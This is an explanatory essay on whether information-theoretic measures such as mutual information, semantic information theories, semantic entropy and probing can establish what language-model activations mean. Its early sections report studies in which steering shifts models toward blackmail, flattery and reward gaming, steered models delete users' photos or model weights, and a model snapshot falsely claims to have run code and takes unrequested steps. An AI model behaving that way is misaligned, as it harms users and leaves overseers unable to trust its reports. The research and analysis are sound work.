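# Can information-theoretic quantities ground claims about what a model means?

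## The claim that a model's state means something, and the measures offered for it

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, founded it in 1948 to work out how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry, and neuroscientists, linguists and philosophers have used it since. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now use it to support claims about what a network's internal states mean, although Shannon set questions of meaning aside.

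A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the list a layer outputs for a given input is called an *activation*. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Researchers look for patterns in activations that correlate with some property of the input, such as the mood of a story or the location of a city. When they find one, they often write that the activation "represents" or "encodes" the property.

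Philosophers distinguish two parts of the claim that a model's state means something. The *vehicle* is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, in this case the activation. The *content* is what that state represents, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. With a road map, the vehicle is paper and ink, and the content is a layout of streets, which may be wrong. Measurements on a network directly describe the vehicle, but how far they also establish its content is in dispute.

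### Three claims from 2026

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave them a *direction* for each emotion, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. One can score any new activation by how far it points in that direction. They interpret these directions "as encoding the broad concept of a particular emotion".

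They also steered the model by adding the directions to its activations. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Steering also influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or gamed the scoring of a task. If the interpretation is right, a safety team could watch for desperation inside the model before anything shows in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues add that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

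The stakes are higher still for pain, because most people think that feeling pain is enough to earn a human or animal moral protection. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 models with downloadable weights. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain in a wide sense that includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five are controls that share a feature with pain but don't involve it, such as fear or the feel of sunlight on skin. The direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after a step that removes the variation most prominent among the controls. On held-back sentences from the more naturally worded version of the dataset, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the model.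 Steered and fine-tuned models of the Qwen 2.5 family then pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues state their conclusion without qualification in the paper's subtitle, "LLMs Represent Self-Directed Harm and Act on It".

A third claim comes from a developer's own safety evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes work with a natural language autoencoder, a system that takes an activation and produces a description of it in English. In one coding session an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 reported how its strategy had performed "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The descriptions of the activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic sorted such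 findings into patterns. In one, the model takes a consequential step that the user did not ask for, but "internally represents the user as having approved it". In another, the model does something that it represents as wrong or against the rules, and describes it as routine. From outside, the two can look much the same. The first would be a mistake about permission and the second a knowing violation, and only the content that Anthropic assigns to the activations separates them. (Anthropic did not regard any of the patterns as a sign of significant misalignment.)

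### How much, about what, and whether it represents at all

Many of these claims rest on a *probe*, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A property is *decodable* if a probe of some stated kind can predict it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) states the usual inference, that reasonable accuracy suggests the model encodes the property. The problem is that this inference uses a single accuracy figure, or a single count of bits, to answer three questions. How much information does the state carry about the property? Is the state about that property, or about something correlated with it? And is the state a representation, which the model uses to stand in for the property, or does it only contain a trace of the property?

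A high score more or less shows how much information a model's state carries, but it can leave open what that information is about. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic scored transcripts along three directions to measure whether the model distinguishes tests from real use. One direction came from a single pair of sentences. The first describes an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with a user, and the second describes an AI having a conversation with a user. The sentences differ in whether there is a test, whether the conversation is simulated, length, and register, and the direction between them might track any of these differences. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem that probes "may encode spurious concepts".

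Tagliabue and colleagues examined this much more carefully in their pain study, but the question remains. They added sentences that describe injuries and state that the person feels no pain. In every model, these scored below the pain sentences, as one would hope, but above all the other controls. The direction therefore responds somewhat to injury itself, and the researchers accept injury as a minor confound.

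Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, went further and used no language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near a given word in a large body of text, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each pain or control sentence, ignoring their order, and built a pain direction from the averages. Along this direction, a pain sentence scored higher than a control 85 to 88% of the time. Most of the language models did better, and the comparison leaves out the steering experiments. But much of the separation is present before any network has processed the sentence, so the separation alone cannot favour the claim that a model's state is about pain over the claim that it is about the kinds of words that tend to appear with pain.

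Whether a state represents anything at all is another question. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a probe may be able to decode a feature even if the model does not rely on that feature to make predictions. Steering results like those of Sofroniew and Tagliabue and their colleagues are meant to show such reliance, and they are a different kind of evidence from a separation score.

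Smoke means fire, and the word "smoke" means smoke, but "means" describes a different relation in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) classes the first as natural meaning, a correlation between events in the world, and contrasts it with the information that language encodes. Natural meaning cannot be false. If a stage machine produced the smoke, the smoke did not mean fire, and anyone who inferred a fire made the mistake. The word, however, keeps its meaning in a lie, in a novel and in clean air. People mostly say "smoke" when there is none nearby, so hearing the word reduces uncertainty about nearby smoke only slightly, perhaps less than hearing someone cough does, even though the word means smoke and the cough does not.

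A state can carry a lot of information about something without having a content that could be false, and it can have a definite content while carrying little information. An activation that regularly occurs with frustrated messages means frustration at least in the way that smoke means fire. Anthropic's statement about user approval needs more than this. It attributes to an activation a content that was false on that occasion, since the user never approved, and so it treats the activation as having meaning in the way a word does.

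### Entropy, mutual information and the limits on processing

On the first page of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) grants that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to things or are correlated with them. He then writes: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The engineer needs equipment that works for whichever message the sender picks from a set of possible messages. A teletype with 32 symbols can convey five bits per symbol, whether the message is a birth announcement or gibberish, because five yes-or-no choices single out one symbol from 32.

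*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, an exposition of the theory, makes the same point, that a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent in information. Weaver adds a less often quoted qualification, that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning. Philosophers still disagree about how much Shannon's remark rules out. Shannon did not expect one notion of information to serve every purpose, and the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a 1950 comment to that effect.

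The quantities themselves are simple to state. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The *conditional entropy* H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after Y is known.

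*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Mutual information is zero when X and Y are statistically independent and positive otherwise. It is also symmetric, so Y carries exactly as much information about X as X carries about Y. Representation is not symmetric in this way. If an activation represents the mood of a film review, the mood does not thereby represent the activation. Mutual information therefore cannot, on its own, identify which of two variables is the vehicle and which belongs to the content.

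Dividing mutual information by an entropy makes the measure asymmetric. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues argue that the absolute number of bits is not very useful, and they offer two ratios for a neural response r and a feature s. Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. For example, an activation made of thousands of numbers may determine whether a review is favourable, which gives a sensitivity of 1, but have a specificity close to zero because it also varies with everything else in the text. The ratios are more useful than the number of bits, but they too measure only statistical association.

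*Conditional mutual information* asks how much X and Y have to do with each other once a third variable C is already known:

$$I(X;Y|C) = H(X|C) - H(X|Y,C)$$

Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response that tracks only the colour of apples. If the red apples of some variety tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, the response also carries information about ripeness. If we hold colour fixed by comparing only green apples, the response no longer carries that information.

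The last tool is a theorem. Suppose T depends on X only by way of Y, so that there is a chain from X to Y to T. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(X;T) \le I(X;Y)$$

Processing Y cannot add information about X. A photocopier can make a blurred photograph easier to read by raising the contrast, but it cannot restore a face that the blur destroyed.

Counting bits is a problematic way to find representations, because processing an input cannot add information about its properties. In a trained network with fixed weights, every activation is computed from the input, so the text of a review has at least as much information about the review's mood as any layer does. If more information made for a better representation, the text itself would be the best representation of any of its properties, and no layer could improve on it. Pohl and colleagues describe the same situation in the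 visual system. Sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas, and sensitivity to the category can only stay the same or fall in later areas. Later areas gain specificity to the category and indifference to details such as the object's orientation. Processing improves how the information is arranged, which the total in bits does not measure.

### A film-review model small enough to calculate

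Real activations have thousands of dimensions and their true probabilities are unknown, so a toy model is easier to analyse. Suppose a model labels film reviews. Let Z be a review's verdict, favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, and let W be the presence or absence of an exclamation mark. Exclamation marks appear in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, so W matches Z in 90% of reviews.

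The model has two units, each either on or off. Unit R copies W, so it is on exactly when there is an exclamation mark. Unit Q responds to the wording of the review and matches Z in 95% of cases for either verdict. Given Z, Q's errors are independent of W. The output B, the label the model prints, copies Q, and R has no causal effect on it.

Start with R and Z. Before one looks at R, the uncertainty about Z is 1 bit. Afterwards, Z has one value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, as with the biased coin above, which leaves 0.469 bits:

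$$I(R;Z) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

For Q the remaining split is 0.95 to 0.05, with an entropy of 0.286 bits:

$$I(Q;Z) = 1 - 0.286 = 0.714 \text{ bits}$$

R and the output B take one more step. They agree when both match Z, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and also when both miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. That makes 86% agreement. B is favourable half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a split of 0.86 to 0.14 leaves 0.584 bits of it:

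$$I(R;B) = 1 - 0.584 = 0.416 \text{ bits}$$

| Pair | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| R and the verdict Z | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Q and the verdict Z | 95% | 0.714 bits |
| R and the output B | 86% | 0.416 bits |

R detects exclamation marks and carries a full bit of information about W. A researcher who trained a probe on R would correctly find that the probe predicts the verdict with 90% accuracy, and might well report that R represents whether a review is favourable. But R plays no part in producing the label, so switching it off for every review would leave every label unchanged. R still carries 0.416 bits of information about the label because R and B both depend on the verdict, R through punctuation and B through wording.

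Conditional mutual information reveals this. Among favourable reviews, R is on 90% of the time whether or not the model labels them correctly. R and B are also independent among unfavourable reviews, so I(R;B|Z) = 0. But the check works only because the toy model has a single common cause and Z measures it perfectly. In the apple experiment of Pohl and colleagues, one brain area only receives spillover from the response that affects eating. Its activity carries information about the apple's ripeness and about whether the person eats it, but does not help cause the eating. Outside a toy model, there may always be another common cause that nobody recorded, so Pohl and colleagues hold that no amount of observational data can settle whether such a dependence is causal.

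## Measures of how much a sentence says

Two variables can have mutual information without either of them being about anything. Several theories with "semantic" in their names start from things that already have a meaning, usually sentences. With any such theory, the first thing to check is whether it explains meaning or takes it as given. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on semantic information gives a definition common in computing and information management: information is well-formed, meaningful data. Data count as meaningful if they comply with the meanings of a chosen code or language, so someone must have fixed those meanings already. (Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert use "semantic information" for something else, the correlations with its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing.)

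### Counting the possibilities a sentence rules out

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked out the first detailed theory of this kind. They had noticed that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory. Their theory covers only declarative sentences, and they say at the start that it will "presuppose a certain language system". The languages they use are very simple, with names for a finite number of things, words for a finite number of properties, and connectives such as "not", "and" and "or".

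A *state description* is a complete account of how things might be, so far as the language can express it. For example, a language might be able to state just three independent facts about a house: the door is locked (A), the window is shut (B), and the heating is on (C). Each fact either holds or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions. The content of a sentence is, in effect, the set of state descriptions that it rules out. "A and B" is true in two of the eight and rules out the other six, including all four that "A" rules out. This satisfies Carnap and Bar-Hillel's condition that one sentence includes all the information in another exactly when the first logically implies the second. Shannon's theory has no such condition, because it doesn't deal with what follows from a message.

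To get from the content to an amount, let p(s) be the probability that the sentence s is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures:

$$\mathrm{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{inf}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

If all eight state descriptions are equally probable, cont is the share of them the sentence rules out, and inf is the number of times the sentence halves the possibilities.

| Sentence | True in how many of 8 states | cont | inf (bits) |
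|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 6 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| not A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A and B and C | 1 | 0.875 | 3 |
| A and not A | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula for inf looks like Shannon's, since entropy is the average of −log₂ p, but their p is how much of the space of possibilities a sentence leaves open, while Shannon's is how often a source sends a message. If an alarm company texts "the door is locked" every night, the text carries almost no information in Shannon's sense, but the sentence still has an inf of 1 bit.

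The two measures fit different intuitions about information. Suppose you learn A, then B, then C. By inf, each fact adds 1 bit, which seems right for independent facts. By cont, they add 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. This also makes sense, because "A" and "B" both rule out the two states in which neither holds, and cont counts those states only once. But inf allows two sentences to carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. If "A" and another sentence each leave four of the eight states open, with only one in common, each carries 1 bit, but together they carry 3. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that our intuitions about "amount of information" are inconsistent and that the phrase covers at least two ideas.

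The table gives "A" and "not A" the same numbers. Someone who learns only that a sentence carries 1 bit can't tell whether the door is locked or unlocked, or whether the sentence is about the door at all. This doesn't depend on the equal probabilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that equal probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience, and they prefer other weightings for ordinary scientific purposes. But every weighting they admit treats a basic property and its opposite alike. So in a language whose basic words include "alive" and "has rabies", "the patient is alive" and "the patient has rabies" each carry 1 bit.

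"A" and "not A" differ in content because they rule out opposite halves of the eight states. So the theory includes content in a proper sense, as well as a quantity. However, Carnap and Bar-Hillel get the content from the rules of the language, which specify the states in which each sentence is true. They then compute the amount from the content, and one cannot recover the content from the amount.

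### Contradictions, and whether information has to be true

The last row of the table shows a well-known problem. "The door is locked and not locked" rules out every state, so it has the highest possible cont and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel anticipated this and replied that semantic information in their sense does not imply truth, that a false sentence which says a lot is highly informative, and that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Every logical or mathematical truth, including 17 × 19 = 323, gets zero. They replied that the measure suits an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and that the same sentence may be informative to a real person in some other sense.

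Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, was not satisfied with the reply about contradictions. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, he argues that false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. He would keep cont only as a measure of how much data a message contains, and only for messages that are neither certainly true nor certainly false.

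Floridi's own measure starts from the actual situation and asks how far a sentence is from it. The distance, θ, is 0 for a sentence that describes the situation precisely and correctly. For any other true sentence, θ is the share of possible situations in which it would be true, so vaguer truths are further away. For a false description, θ is the share of its component claims that are wrong, with a minus sign. Floridi stipulates a distance of −1 for contradictions. The degree of informativeness is then

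$$\iota = 1 - \theta^2$$

Suppose the door is locked, the window shut and the heating on. "A and B" is true in two of the eight states, so θ = 0.25 and its informativeness is 0.94. "A" alone has θ = 0.5 and an informativeness of 0.75. "A or not A" has θ = 1 and scores 0. The contradiction has θ = −1 and also scores 0, which removes the paradox.

The sentence "A and B and not C" gets the heating wrong. One claim in three is false, so θ is −1/3 and the informativeness is 0.89, higher than for the true sentence "A". Floridi accepts that a falsehood close to the truth can be more useful than a vague truth, but he does not count it as information, and several objections to his theory concern this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The caterer would much rather be told "there will be 201", which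 is false, than "there will be between 100 and 200", which is true.

Some philosophers measure information by truthlikeness instead, the closeness of a statement to the complete truth. This also avoids the paradox, and it lets false statements carry information. Giuseppe Primiero drops the truth requirement in his logic of becoming informed, which replaces conditions for truth with conditions for proof. Among those looking for a single definition of information, Dinneen and Brauner found that the requirement gets in the way, while Mingers and Standing defend it. (Fred Dretske, whose theory builds on correlations rather than sentences, requires truth as well.)

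Floridi's requirement that information be true is awkward for claims about what a model means, because a model can represent something false. In Anthropic's example, Mythos 5.1 represented an approval that the user never gave. On Floridi's view, there was no information that the user approved, so something other than information would have to account for the false content. Without the truth requirement, the false content could count as information, but a researcher would still have to explain how the activation came to have it.

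Floridi's measure also requires more prior knowledge than Carnap and Bar-Hillel's. To apply it, one must know both what the sentence means and which situation is actual, a position he calls "localised omniscience". Even with this knowledge, "the door is locked" and "the window is shut" both score 0.75, although they mean different things.

### Entropy over the meanings of a model's answers

Researchers now apply a related idea to language models, mainly to catch false answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that a model gives arbitrarily and that may change if it is run again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

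Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The *semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over groups. In the simplest version, the probability of a group is the share of the answers in it. Without the grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers, and the model would look uncertain when it had only varied its wording.

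Suppose that eight of ten answers say in various words that the capital is Paris, and two say that it is Lyon. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers had different wordings, the entropy over wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Most of that comes from differences in phrasing, which the grouping removes. But eight answers of Lyon and two of Paris would also give 0.722 bits so, as with "A" and "not A", we cannot tell from the number what the model said or whether it was right.

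The method worked well as an error detector. Farquhar and colleagues scored it by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. Unlike the classifier, semantic entropy needs no training examples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples.

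Later tests are more mixed. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on two small open models, judging correctness first by word overlap with a reference answer and then with a language model, which agreed much better with people. Several detectors did far worse when judged by the language model. Semantic entropy was the most stable, with averages of 0.760 and 0.712 under that standard. However, crude rules based only on answer length did about as well or better, so it is hard to know how much of a good score comes from measuring meaning.

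A bigger limitation is that semantic entropy cannot distinguish a wrong answer that a model always gives from a correct one that it always gives. In both cases all the answers fall into one group, so the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from what they aim to detect. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated them by drawing 15 extra samples per question and keeping the wrong answers that every sample repeated. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, mostly no better than guessing, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. Varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased, so the method covers a smaller share of larger models' mistakes.

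Reasoning before answering may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question coincided more often in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability that they coincided rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so agreement between samples is not necessarily a worse guide overall, but the remaining errors are harder to catch by looking for disagreement.

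Something similar happens within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the subsequent false claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them as first ones. A plausible explanation is that the model stays consistent with a false claim once it is in the text. Low semantic entropy is evidence that a model would keep giving the same answer, but people can easily mistake it for evidence that the model knows the answer.

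### Who decides that two answers mean the same

Semantic entropy is "semantic" because it groups answers by meaning, and the grouping relies on a model that can already interpret them. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to determine whether one possible answer entails another. They also tried DeBERTa, a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. They acknowledge that "theories of meaning are contested" and set the dispute aside for specific models and uses. That is reasonable for error detection, but it means their results can't support any particular theory of meaning.

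One of their own examples shows how much the result depends on the judge. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the judge put the answers in different groups and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. If eight of ten such answers gave the full date and two gave only the year, their semantic entropy would be 0.722 bits, as with Paris and Lyon. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under that rule, the same ten answers would form one group and have a semantic entropy of 0.

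Other studies group answers by different criteria. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used GPT-5-mini to group answers by "clinical meaning". Its instructions allowed two answers to count as the same if they recommended the same class of drug. The researchers argue that semantic entropy requires only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, and grouped answers together if the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.75. This method also depends on interpretation, though less obviously, because researchers trained the model to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings and chose the threshold.

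Judges are fairly accurate, at least on short answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited the grouping and found 94% of it correct, with most of the errors being refusals that the judge had wrongly separated. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), three kinds of judge had pairwise agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.89 with groupings made by people. A more sophisticated judge doesn't always help. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with an entailment judge, every detector that relied on agreement lost 1.1 to 2.6 points of AUROC on the two question sets tested, and 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. But the error rate hardly matters to the question of what grounds meaning, because a judge that never made a mistake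 would have to understand the answers perfectly.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activation, which avoids sampling many answers each time. A successful probe would show that the activation carries information about how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. However, the training values come from applying an entailment judge to ten sampled answers, so the method still interprets the English answers rather than the activation.

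All three theories can measure content once somebody has interpreted a language, but an activation comes with no rules for when it is true. Unit R in the film-review model detects exclamation marks and usually matches the verdict. If we treat "R is on" as a sentence, we could read it as "this review has an exclamation mark" or as "this review is favourable". Each reading is true of half the reviews, so each has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit, and we can't use either measure to choose between them. Floridi's measure does separate them for an unfavourable review with an exclamation mark, where only the first is true, but only once we have supplied both readings. To compute a semantic entropy over the states of R and the model's other unit, Q, we would need a judge to decide whether "R is on" entails "Q is on", which depends on what each means.

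## Estimating how much information an activation carries

Researchers can measure how much information an activation carries about a property without interpreting the activation, as long as they know how often each activation occurs with each value of the property. The film-review model came with these probabilities, but a real network doesn't. Its activations hardly ever repeat, so researchers can't get the probabilities by counting. They train a probe and estimate the information from its errors.

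### From a probe's loss to a number of bits

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much information a layer's activation R carries about a review's verdict Z. She runs several thousand labelled reviews through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activation for each. She then trains a probe, a classifier that takes an activation r and outputs a probability q(z|r) for each verdict z. The probe's loss on a review is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct verdict. That is 0 bits if the probe was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave both verdicts 50%, and many bits if it was confident and wrong. Training reduces the average loss, called the *cross-entropy*. She then measures the loss on reviews she held back, because a probe can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

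The expected loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(Z|R) + \text{average } D_{KL}\big(p(z|r)\,\|\,q(z|r)\big)$$

The first part is the conditional entropy, which no probe can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra cost of using the probe's probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is never negative, so the expected loss is at least H(Z|R), and therefore

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|R) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

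Unit R in the film-review model carries 0.531 bits about the verdict. Here are three probes that all pick the likelier verdict but differ in confidence:

| Probability given to the likelier verdict | Accuracy | Loss (bits) | Lower bound on I(R;Z) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

Only a probe that gives the true probabilities reaches the true value. A probe that assigned a probability of 0.9999 to the more likely verdict would have a loss of 1.33 bits and a lower bound of −0.33 bits, which is correct but useless. A low bound can therefore mean that the activation carries little information or that the probe is poor, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

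*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that probing should be understood as estimating mutual information. People describe a probe as a way to measure how much information a network's activations encode about some property, and mutual information is the natural way to make that precise. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest lower bound on the mutual information, so the paper recommends using the best probe researchers can train, however complex it is.

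This went against common practice, since many researchers preferred simple probes for fear that a powerful one would learn the task by itself and reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, in information-theoretic terms, a probe learning the task from the activations is no different from the activations encoding the answer. If a complicated probe predicts the verdicts of new reviews from their activations alone, the information must have been in the activations. This is hard to dispute as a claim about mutual information. It is less clear that mutual information is what people wanted to know, and two results in the same paper count against that idea.

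### BERT against a list of word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google. They estimated how much information its activations carry about a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. BERT's activation for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so as a control they used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with different settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured its loss on a separate test set.

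In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, which is 0.16 bits less. But BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu), by 0.02 to 0.27 bits. The two were nearly equal in Telugu, and fastText did better in Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil and Turkish, by 0.03 to 0.13 bits.

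Pimentel and colleagues interpret the small gains as a sign that a word's part of speech depends little on its context. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most about 12%.

However, the true difference can't be negative. A BERT activation is enough to identify the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. By the data processing inequality, the vector carries no more information about the part of speech than the activation does. The Turkish figure of −0.13 must therefore be an error, and it is larger in magnitude than the gains in Czech and Urdu. Each figure is a difference between two lower bounds, which doesn't bound the true difference. If the probe on BERT underestimates the information by more than the probe on fastText does, the estimates can rank the two in the wrong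 order.

Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because there was a gain for Marathi, with only 2,997 training words, but not for Finnish, with 162,584. The relevant pattern may be harder to find in some activations than in others, even with plenty of data.

### Why every layer can carry the same amount

The second result is a short proof. By the data processing inequality, activations can't carry more information about any property than the text does. Now suppose that different sentences always produce different activations. Mathematicians call such a function *injective*, and it can be run backwards: in principle, the activations determine the sentence. The inequality then applies in both directions. If S is the sentence and R its activations,

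$$I(S;Z) \ge I(R;Z) \ge I(S;Z)$$

so the two are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in BERT's activations is "nonsensical" if the question is how much information they carry, because we know the answer in advance. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its grammar, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

They assumed injectivity, on the grounds that there are infinitely more possible activations than sentences, so a coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for a large class of models, under these conditions:

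- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, in which a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. It has at least one attention head in every block, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation functions tanh and GELU qualify. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not, because it has a corner at zero.
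- The initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, on the full data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token of the final layer. For a single pair of prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so unless it is zero for all weights, it is zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, so with probability one training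 doesn't move the weights into the zero set either. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The network computes that last activation from the activations in any earlier layer, so different prompts must also produce different activations in each earlier layer, taken across all its tokens. In these models, every layer therefore carries exactly as much information about any property as the text does.

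The theorem doesn't match real models exactly. It covers only decoder-only models, which excludes BERT. It treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. It is stated for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam. Someone could also build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

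The experiments suggest that these gaps matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts per model and found no two with the same last-token activation. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. They also recovered prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, using an algorithm that tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activation, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

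The theorem also applies to untrained models. A network with random weights carries as much information about a review's verdict as the same network does after training. Suppose each prompt contains the product of two very large primes. The product determines the middle digit of the smaller prime, so every layer of the untrained network carries complete information about that digit, although nobody knows how to train a probe to find it. If carrying information about a property were enough to represent it, random networks would represent everything their input determines.

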